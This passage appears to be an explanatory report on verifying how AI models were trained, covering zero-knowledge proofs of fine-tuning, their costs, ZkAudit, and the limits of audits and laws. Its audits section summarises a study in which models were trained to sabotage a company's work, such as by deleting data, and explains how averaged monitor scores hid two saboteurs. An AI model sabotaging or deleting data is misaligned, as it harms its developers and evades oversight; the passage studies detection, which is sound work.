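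*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way for a developer to prove how it fine-tuned a language model. The developer commits to the training examples and the initial weights, then proves for each training step that the batch came from those examples and that the update followed the stated method. The system combines these proofs into one short proof. The system covers only low-rank adaptation, which trains a small addition to the original weights.

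Checking such a proof takes less than a second, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compiles the reported computing requirements of different systems. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an earlier figure for an image classifier and adds new figures.

| What the developer proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One complete training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
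| One step of low-rank fine-tuning | Language models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes |
| One step of low-rank fine-tuning, with the 2025 system | Language model of unreported size | 17 to 31 seconds |
| The finished model's loss on a text of 512 tokens | Language models with 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds, for the main operations only |

Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because the systems used different hardware and levels of security. At two to four minutes a step, proving a fine-tuning run of 750 steps, the length of the demonstration training in AuditBench, would take 25 to 50 hours. A company could do this if a regulator required it.

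Proving the entire training of a language model is still far too expensive. Proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a proof of the entire training of the larger Olmo 3 model, which took 56 days and $2.75 million, would occupy the same cluster for about 153 years and cost $2.75 billion. The real ratio might be worse, since full training changes every weight. Proofs are slow partly because they have to account for every intermediate number, and a single fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights produces about 2.9 terabytes of these. Proofs also need exact arithmetic with very large whole numbers, while AI chips are fast because they use small, rounded ones.

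Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Because the weights are fixed before anyone knows the texts, the developer can't prepare the model for the test. The time the proof takes doesn't depend on how long the training took. Although Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, it verifies only the finished model's performance. A developer could pass with a model trained on stolen data if it predicts the auditor's texts well.

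*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that does cover the training. The developer first proves that training on a committed dataset produced the committed weights. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation on the dataset and weights. The hospital could learn what share of the X-rays came from children, with a proof that the answer is correct, and neither it nor a regulator would see any of the records.

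A zero-knowledge proof can thus verify a training process while keeping it secret. The verifier learns that a certain calculation took place and nothing else about it, so the proof discloses only the answers to her questions and doesn't help her understand the training. It also can't check facts outside the calculation. If the developer enters the wrong ages for the patients, the proof will still be valid, but the share of children it confirms will be wrong.

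### Audits in practice

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues found that outside auditors of the leading models generally got little more than black-box access and documents such as model cards. Because these audits examined only the model, auditors could find a harmful answer but not the training examples behind it.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audits in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a researcher who had two hours to study the results identified all five correctly.

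The automated tester alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries averaged the scores and hid the evidence. If 20 of 2,100 conversations get the worst score of 10 and the rest average 2, the average is below 2.1. The researcher succeeded by reading the conversations with the highest scores. His success is weak evidence about models that hide their intentions, since these three were not trained to do so. He also works for the company whose models he audits, so this tested an internal check rather than an independent audit.

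Some laws also call for checks of results only. New York City requires bias audits of automated tools that help employers make decisions about workers. An auditor can measure this bias from a tool's decisions. Such an audit could have exposed the bias in Amazon's program for screening CVs, but it wouldn't have identified which CVs in the training data had taught the program to mark women down.

The European Union's rules extend to the training process, since the AI Office can demand documents on a developer's data, methods and reasons. But the developer writes these documents, which need only describe the training. They don't have to include the checkpoints or the order of the data, which an official would need to re-run even one segment. By contrast, anyone can re-run a step of Open-1B's training without asking the developers.
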